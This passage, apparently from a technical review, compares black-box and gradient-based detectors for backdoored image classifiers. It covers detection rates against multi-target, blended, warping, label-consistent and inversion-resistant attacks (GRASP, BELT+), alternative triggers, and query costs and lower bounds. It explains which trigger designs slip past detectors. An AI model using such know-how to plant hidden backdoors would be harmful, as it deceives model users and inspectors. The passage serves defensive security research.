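Chen and colleagues also trained digit classifiers in which a single trigger had several targets. They labelled each triggered training image with a random class from a set of three, five or seven. DeepInspect detected the backdoor with three and five targets but missed it with seven, and Neural Cleanse missed it every time.

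If the model divides triggered images evenly among three classes, the planted trigger succeeds only about 33% of the time for each class, and a search that requires 99% success will reject it. If seven of ten classes are infected, the median trigger size comes from an infected class, so no class stands out. Chen and colleagues suggest changing DeepInspect's loss so that any of several classes counts as a success. The inspector would then have to guess which classes to include, and there are 120 ways to choose three classes from ten.

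In AEVA's tests, each infected class had its own 2 × 2 trigger. AEVA was right on at least 78.3% of the CIFAR-10 models as long as fewer than three of the ten classes were infected. Each additional infected class widens the spread of the scores, which lowers the anomaly index of all the infected classes.

Guo and colleagues argue that infecting many classes lowers the model's accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy fell by about three percentage points when they infected more than 14 of the 200 classes. An inspector without a clean model for comparison would not notice such a drop. Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that the attack remains practical on tasks with few classes, where the outlier test is weakest.

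DeBackdoor's cutoff doesn't depend on the other classes, but a trigger with random targets would still score low because it sends only some of the images to any one class.

### Triggers that are not fixed patches

A mask and a pattern put the same colours on the same pixels of every picture. The further attacks that Dong and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10 all did the same, so B3D's good results are little evidence that it can find other forms of trigger. The trigger in their blended attack was a 3 × 3 square at 20% opacity. B3D found the backdoor in all 50 models, and its masks averaged 0.9 pixels, compared with 3.5 for solid squares of the same size. A model that has learned to react to a faint square probably needs only one solid pixel to react the same way.

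The label-consistent attack adds the trigger only to training pictures that already belong to the target class, and distorts those pictures so that the model has to rely on the trigger. Every label is correct, so checking the training data for wrong labels does not reveal the attack. The model still responds to a small patch, however, and B3D missed only three of 50 such models, the same number as Neural Cleanse. B3D-SS missed none. B3D also succeeded on three models trained with data augmentation and on one with separate triggers for two classes, but four models are too few to show how often it would fail.

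AEVA was tested mainly on small patches too. In tests on Tiny ImageNet with three other trigger shapes, it was right about 93.3%, 93.3% and 90.0% of the models, with 30 models per shape. *AEVA* calls its scattered-pixel triggers "dynamic", but later papers use that word for triggers that differ from image to image, which are a much harder test.

The WaNet attack warps the image instead of adding a fixed patch. A one-pixel shift leaves a plain blue sky unchanged but can turn white into red at the edge of a sign, and no single mask and pattern can reproduce both effects. When Popovic and colleagues tested detectors on WaNet models, AEVA performed close to random guessing, and B3D beat chance only on MNIST. DeBackdoor separated the backdoored models from the clean ones perfectly, but it had a template for this kind of warp.

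LIRA's faint noise also differs for each picture, yet AEVA and B3D did better on it than on WaNet. Popovic and colleagues explain that a model trained on such noise incidentally learns to respond to some fixed patterns, which a search can find. DeBackdoor relies on these patterns too, but its 95% cutoff suits LIRA even less well when the attack sends each class to a different target. In that case, the best triggers averaged 67.8% on CIFAR-10 and 59.3% on GTSRB, although the scores of backdoored and clean models did not overlap.

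DeBackdoor was worst at detecting triggers that change the whole image and work on only one source class. The table gives the percentage of backdoored models it detected, with false-alarm rates of at most 4%.

| Models | Trigger works on | Patch | Blended pattern | Photo filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | Any class | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| GTSRB, GoogLeNet | Any class | 100 | 98 | 96 |
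| ImageNet subset, ResNet-50 | Any class | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| MNIST, small network | Any class | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | One class | 88 | 97 | 100 |
| GTSRB, GoogLeNet | One class | 100 | 76 | 74 |
| ImageNet subset, ResNet-50 | One class | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| MNIST, small network | One class | 100 | 97 | 100 |

The two low figures are both for road signs. FreeEagle, which uses gradients, also caught 76% of the models with the blended pattern, but caught 84% of those with the filter. Popovic and colleagues do not explain the drop. One possible cause is that DeBackdoor takes the highest score over all 1,806 pairs of source and target signs. Some pairs, such as two speed limits, look so alike that a faint change to the whole picture might make even a clean model classify one as the other. Clean models would then also get high scores, making the backdoored ones harder to pick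 out.

Neural Cleanse, which looks for a trigger that works on images from every class, did far worse. On road signs, it detected 33% of the blended backdoors and 4% of the filter backdoors.

A trigger can also be an ordinary part of the scene. Popovic and colleagues tested models that misclassify a ram only when it stands in a green meadow. DeBackdoor detected all of these models, FreeEagle detected 62%, and Neural Cleanse detected none. The meadow has no fixed shape or position, so DeBackdoor probably succeeded by finding a different trigger with the same effect.

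Planting more triggers can make a backdoor easier or harder to find, depending on the detector. AEVA became less accurate when one class had several trigger patches. In contrast, the detectors that Popovic and colleagues compared with DeBackdoor tended to do better as the number of triggers rose, because finding any one trigger was enough. They tested these detectors on c-BaN, an attack that generates many patches in varying places for several target classes.

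Popovic and colleagues compare DeBackdoor to antivirus software, which can miss a new threat until someone adds a description of it. Hwang and Seok cite several recent attacks designed to resist trigger inversion, so a search that finds nothing does not prove a model is clean.

### Finding a trigger the attacker never planted

A search can also find a working trigger that isn't the attacker's. The patches B3D recovered were often in a different place from the planted ones and had different colours, because a backdoored model responds to a range of triggers. Data augmentation probably widens that range, because shifting and flipping the training pictures also moves the trigger. In a model that Dong and colleagues trained this way, a one-pixel trigger worked in many positions.

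Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) show in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that patterns that look quite different from the planted trigger can reliably activate the same backdoor. To construct these alternative triggers, they compare the model's internal representations of clean and triggered images to find the direction in which the trigger moves an image. They then optimize a new pattern to both produce the target class and move images in that direction. They also offer a proof that backdoor training inevitably creates alternative triggers, and their experiments are consistent with it.

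The method starts from a known trigger and reads the model's internal layers, so an inspector who can only send queries can't use it. The finding still helps that inspector detect a backdoor, because there is more than one trigger to find. But the recovered patch may look nothing like the attacker's, so a security team that looks for that patch on real road signs or in stored camera pictures could miss every actual attack.

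It also makes repair less certain. Abad and colleagues report that defences which remove the planted trigger often leave the backdoor in place, so alternative triggers still work. Retraining a model to ignore one recovered patch could fail in the same way. REStore, which removes the recovered trigger from each incoming picture, could let a different trigger through. Dong and colleagues' filter is safer here because it should also catch other triggers for the same class.

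### Naming the attacker's target

An alternative trigger activates the same backdoor, so it still leads to the attacker's target class. A working trigger for a class the attacker did not target, like the one B3D recovered for class 9, is a bigger problem for an inspector trying to identify the target, because testing both triggers on new images would not show which class the attacker chose.

B3D and Neural Cleanse most often flag other classes alongside the target when the trigger is very small. Among 43 road-sign models with one-pixel triggers, B3D did this in 33. It did so in 16 of 43 models with 2 × 2 triggers and nine of 43 with 3 × 3 triggers. The corresponding counts for Neural Cleanse were 29, 16 and four. Small triggers therefore make the target harder to identify, although the backdoor itself is easy to detect. Large triggers are more likely to go undetected.

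Some classes are easy targets even without a backdoor. When Popovic and colleagues ran DeBackdoor on clean models for four datasets, the best trigger tended to target one particular class in three of them. On MNIST that class was the digit 8, and every wrong target DeBackdoor returned for a backdoored MNIST model was also 8. If the class flagged in a suspect model is also the easiest target in a clean model for a similar task, the flag is much weaker evidence of an attack on that class.

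When a search flags several classes, the inspector should report all of them, with the size of each trigger and its success rate on pictures that the search did not use. These results show which classes someone can force the model to choose, but not who made that possible or whether it was deliberate. An inspector who can get the training data may find better evidence there. Pictures in a flagged class that share an odd mark, especially if their labels are wrong, are much stronger evidence that an attacker chose that class than the size of the trigger is. A label-consistent attack leaves no wrong labels, so the inspector has to look for shared marks as well as wrong labels.

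## What the search costs in queries and time

A search takes computing time even when the inspector has the model's weights. An inspector who uses an API also pays for every query, and the vendor may limit the number of queries per second. Query-based searches need tens of thousands to millions of queries for each class, and as the number of classes grows, the total rises much faster for some methods than for others.

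### Queries for each class

In each step of Neural Cleanse, every image passes through the model once forward and once backward. A backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass, so a step costs about as much as three queries per image. B3D estimates the same slopes from 50 random masks and 50 random patterns, which takes 100 queries per image. The cost of searching one class is

100 × images per minibatch × iterations

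Dong and colleagues run the search until it converges and don't report the minibatch size or the number of iterations, but their results imply a minimum number of iterations. For 3 × 3 triggers on CIFAR-10, B3D's masks averaged 3.5 pixels out of 1,024, so the average probability of covering a pixel ended near 0.0034. If a pixel starts at a probability of 0.5, its θm has to fall from 0 to −2.84 to reach that average. Adam moves θm by at most about 0.05 per iteration, so this takes at least 57 iterations, or 182,400 queries with 32 images per minibatch.

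A real search takes longer because the estimates are noisy and the weight λ changes as it runs. A search with 1,000 iterations requires 3.2 million queries per class. Dong and colleagues got similar results with 20 draws and with 50, so an inspector with limited queries can probably cut these figures by 60%.

B3D-SS also needs queries to make its images. For CIFAR-10, this takes 5 million queries, from 100 updates of 50,000 queries each. The inspector does this only once per model, because the same images are used for every class.

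DeBackdoor, by Popovic and colleagues, scores both the current trigger and an altered copy at every step. With 32 images and the 10,000 steps they used for patches, it needs 640,000 queries per class. An inspector who keeps the same 32 images throughout can store and reuse the current trigger's score, which halves the total to 320,000. Searching for a warp takes 1,000 steps, or 32,000 queries with stored scores.

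In its main settings, AEVA uses 40 images per class and 200 noisy copies for each slope estimate, and it handles each image separately. For one candidate class in a CIFAR-10 model, one round of estimates therefore takes 9 × 40 × 200 = 72,000 queries. The binary search that brings each image to the decision boundary adds about ten queries per image, or 5%. The perturbations need several rounds to settle, and ten rounds of estimates would take 720,000 queries.

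The number of queries REStore needs depends on how rare working patches are. In the earlier example, with one working patch in a million, importance splitting used about 11,000 patches. Testing each on 200 images would take 2.2 million queries, plus those for rejected copies.

The next table gives the total queries for a whole model, in millions. The totals are based on the assumption that each estimate or step takes the same number of queries on larger models, and they leave out AEVA's binary searches.

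| Search | 10 classes | 43 classes | 200 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| B3D, 57 iterations (minimum) | 1.8 | 7.8 | 36 |
| B3D, 1,000 iterations | 32 | 138 | 640 |
| DeBackdoor, patch template | 3.2 | 14 | 64 |
| AEVA, one round | 0.7 | 14 | 318 |
| AEVA, ten rounds | 7.2 | 144 | 3,184 |

AEVA's total number of queries rises with the square of the number of classes, because it computes perturbations towards each class from all the others. It needs fairly few queries on a ten-class model, but is impractical on one with 200 classes unless the inspector can run the model locally. Using source images from only eight classes would cut one round for 200 classes from 318 million queries to about 13 million, but AEVA then misses more backdoors.

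DeBackdoor's search for triggers that work on only one source class also needs many queries, because it runs once for each pair of classes. It would take 29 million queries for a ten-class model and 578 million for a road-sign model.

### Hours and dollars

If a vendor charges $1 per 1,000 images and its API answers 20 queries a second, DeBackdoor's 3.2 million queries for a ten-class model would cost $3,200 and take 44 hours. B3D with 1,000 iterations would cost $32,000 and take about 18 days. On a graphics card that classifies 10,000 small images a second, the two searches would take 5 and 53 minutes. The number of queries is therefore a serious obstacle mainly when someone else runs the model.

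If the API accepts many queries at once, the waiting time depends on how many steps must run in sequence. In each B3D iteration, the inspector can send the queries for all 50 masks together and then those for all 50 patterns. A thousand iterations take 2,000 batches, or 100 seconds if a batch takes 50 milliseconds. DeBackdoor needs the result of each change before it can make the next, so its 10,000 steps take at least 500 seconds per class, though it can search several classes in parallel.

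An embedded device usually classifies one picture at a time. At 30 pictures a second, a camera unit would need 6.7 hours for one round of AEVA on a ten-class model. On a model that recognizes 43 kinds of road sign, one round would take five and a half days and ten rounds nearly two months. Using source images of only eight of the signs would shorten a round to about a day.

An inspector should also get the vendor's permission first. AEVA sends long runs of nearly identical pictures, as a label-only attack does, so a vendor that watches for attacks may block the account partway through.

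### When one generator is faster than many searches

When the search uses gradients, the number of classes affects the running time less if some of the computation is shared across classes, as it is in DeepInspect, which uses a single generator. Chen and colleagues timed DeepInspect and Neural Cleanse on the same graphics card, an Nvidia RTX 2080 with 8 GB of memory. Both times include recovering the inverted images, and DeepInspect's also includes training the auto-encoder.

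Their paper reports only relative times. The last column of the table converts these to a common unit by dividing DeepInspect's total time by the average time Neural Cleanse spent on one class of the same model.

| Model | Classes | Faster method | Speed advantage | DeepInspect's run, in Neural Cleanse classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 10 | Neural Cleanse | 1.7 times | 17 |
| GTSRB road signs | 43 | Neural Cleanse | 1.2 times | 52 |
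| ResNet-18 | 1,000 | DeepInspect | 5.3 times | 189 |
| Faces | 2,622 | DeepInspect | 9.7 times | 270 |

The face model has 262 times as many classes as the digit model, but DeepInspect's total in this unit was only about 16 times as large. The generator takes a lot of work up front, and in the larger models that work is spread over many more classes.

The auto-encoder also saved time on the large models. Chen and colleagues point out that Neural Cleanse can't use one, because it searches for the mask and the pattern separately.

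The two methods must take equal time at some number of classes between 43 and 1,000. Interpolating between the two ratios on a logarithmic scale gives about 60, but this is only a guess because the two models differ in architecture and image size. For small models, the speed difference is too small to decide between the methods, but an inspector without clean data should still prefer DeepInspect because it is more reliable on inverted images.

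A generator might also save queries for an inspector who can see only the model's output probabilities. Training one with estimated slopes would take 8 million queries for all classes together, by the earlier estimate, compared with 138 million for B3D with 1,000 iterations on 43 classes. That approach is untested, and more classes would probably require more training steps.

### The cost of guessing at random

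These counts describe particular algorithms, and a better algorithm might need far fewer queries. Hwang and Seok study the minimum number of queries any algorithm would need. In their task, called functional recovery, the inspector has a list of candidate triggers and a known target class, and succeeds by returning any functional trigger, meaning a candidate whose attack success rate is at least a threshold τ, such as 0.9. Each model output counts as one query, and computation between queries does not count.

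As a baseline, Hwang and Seok analyse an inspector who guesses at random. The inspector draws L candidates, tests each on r fresh inputs and returns any whose measured success rate is at least τ. Let ρ be the probability that a random candidate works, and suppose that every candidate's true success rate is at least η above or below τ. Then

probability of failure ≤ (1 − ρ)^L + 2L · e^(−2rη²)

The term (1 − ρ)^L is the chance that none of the L candidates works. The other term limits the chance that a measured rate falls on the wrong side of τ. To keep the total below δ, it is enough to make each term at most δ/2, which gives

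L = (1/ρ) · ln(2/δ),  r = (1/(2η²)) · ln(4L/δ)

with both rounded up. Suppose 1% of candidates work, the margin η is 0.1 and the inspector accepts a 10% chance of failure. Then L = 100 × ln 20, which rounds up to 300 candidates, and r = 50 × ln 12,000, which rounds up to 470 inputs. The search takes 300 × 470 = 141,000 queries. Halving the margin to 0.05 makes r four times as large and raises the total to about 564,000.

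The rarity of working candidates matters much more. If only one in a million works, the formulas give about 2.8 billion queries for random guessing, compared with a few million for importance splitting in the REStore example. Splitting needs far fewer queries because it improves on patches that partly work, whereas random guessing picks each candidate without using earlier results.

An inspector can guess at random with far fewer than 141,000 queries. Most random patches flip almost no images, so the inspector could first test each candidate on ten images and keep only those that flip at least five. A trigger with a 90% success rate would almost never fail this test. Screening 300 candidates takes 3,000 queries, and fully testing each survivor takes another 470.

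The analysis assumes a known target class, but the same queries can test every class, because the inspector can count how many images the classifier assigns to each class when a given patch is added. B3D, DeBackdoor and AEVA have to run a new search for each class.

### Same success rates, different costs

Hwang and Seok prove that an inspector cannot, in general, predict the number of queries a search needs from how well triggers work and how often the model returns each label. They construct two families of models, FAST and SLOW, that match on both measures but require very different numbers of queries.

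In one version, each family has 24 models and shares a list of 24 candidate triggers. Each model responds to exactly one trigger on the list, and no two models in a family respond to the same one. The inspector knows how each model in the family answers every query but not which model is under inspection. Finding a trigger that works therefore means identifying the model.

Hwang and Seok call 16 of the models core models, and the families differ only in the wrong answers these models give. When the inspector tries one of eight particular triggers, a core model returns label 1 or label 2, neither of which is the target class. In the FAST family, this label reveals one binary digit of the model's number. Four well-chosen triggers reveal all four digits, enough to distinguish the 16 core models.

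In the SLOW family, eight of the core models form a hard group, and each query with the same triggers can separate only one of them from the rest. In the worst case, the inspector rules out one model at a time and needs seven queries to find the right one. The other eight core models give the opposite labels, so each of these queries gets label 1 from eight core models and label 2 from eight, as in the other family. Counting labels therefore doesn't reveal the difference between the two families.

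The table gives the number of queries that the best possible strategy needs in the worst case. For a family of H models, where H is at least 12, this number is log₂(2H/3) for FAST, H/3 − 1 for SLOW, and H − 1 for either family with yes/no answers.

| Models in the family | FAST | SLOW | Either family, yes/no answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 24 | 4 | 7 | 23 |
| 48 | 5 | 15 | 47 |
| 3,072 | 11 | 1,023 | 3,071 |

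Yes/no answers show only whether the model returned the target class. They hide the labels 1 and 2, which removes the difference between the two families. Each query then tests one trigger, and in either family a "no" rules out one model.

The gap persists if the inspector accepts some risk of failure. With 3,072 models and a 50% chance of failure, SLOW still needs at least 511 queries, while FAST needs 10 or 11. The gap also persists in a variant Hwang and Seok built, in which each model has two working triggers and shares each of them with another model. With 48 models in this variant, the best strategies need four queries for FAST and eight for SLOW.

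Real networks can behave like the models in these families. Hwang and Seok trained CIFAR-10 classifiers to reproduce the families of 12, 24 and 48 models, using 4 × 4 black-and-white patterns in one corner as triggers. All 6,048 answers they checked matched the design, and every model responded only to its intended trigger. The lowest accuracy on clean images was 94.5%, compared with 95.1% for the clean starting model, so a customer measuring accuracy would hardly notice the difference.

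Each network had to be trained on every trigger in the list, with a prescribed label for each trigger. An ordinary attacker trains the model on one trigger, and nobody has shown that the wrong labels of ordinary backdoored models follow either pattern. A real inspector also has no complete list of possible models to eliminate. The proof therefore rules out a general formula for the cost based on success rates and label counts, but it gives no estimate of how many queries a particular inspection will take.

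### Success within a fixed number of queries

Hwang and Seok also ran a search on ordinary backdoored models, which comes closer to a real inspection. They trained 24 sets of CIFAR-10 classifiers. Each set had one model with a BadNets trigger and two trained with methods that make the trigger harder to recover, GRASP and BELT+. GRASP adds noise to the trigger's pixels in some training pictures, and BELT+ leaves out one of the trigger's nine pixels in some. These pictures keep their correct labels, which teaches the model to ignore inexact copies of the trigger. Most searches depend on the model responding to such copies.

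The search tried patterns of white pixels within an 8 × 8 region. It started with 16 random patterns and then changed one pixel at a time, using a statistical model to predict which changes would help. Testing each pattern took 96 queries. For each attack, the table gives the percentage of 120 trials in which the search returned a trigger that worked on at least 90% of new images. Where the figures for yes/no answers and full labels differ, the table gives both, with the yes/no figure first.

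| Queries | BadNets | GRASP | BELT+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 10.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 8,192 | 37.5 | 1.7 | 0 |
| 32,768 | 86.7 / 89.2 | 8.3 / 7.5 | 0 |

Full labels made no consistent difference. This agrees with the theory, which only guarantees that the best strategy with full labels is at least as good as the best one with yes/no answers. This search may also have made poor use of the extra information.

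The BadNets results give a rough idea of how common working triggers are. The first 1,536 queries test only the 16 random patterns, and at least one of these worked in 10.8% of trials. If the patterns succeed independently, about 0.7% of random patterns work on average, or more if the share varies between models. At 0.7%, with the same margin and risk as before, the random-sampling bound requires about 200,000 queries. The search reached nearly 90% success with a sixth as many queries.

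At $1 per 1,000 images, 32,768 queries cost $33. A real inspection would cost more, because this search was given the target class, the trigger's colour and the region to search. Hwang and Seok also developed and tested the search on the same models, so it may do worse on others. If an inspector spends the same amount and finds nothing, that is some evidence against a simple white patch in that region, but almost none against an attack like BELT+.
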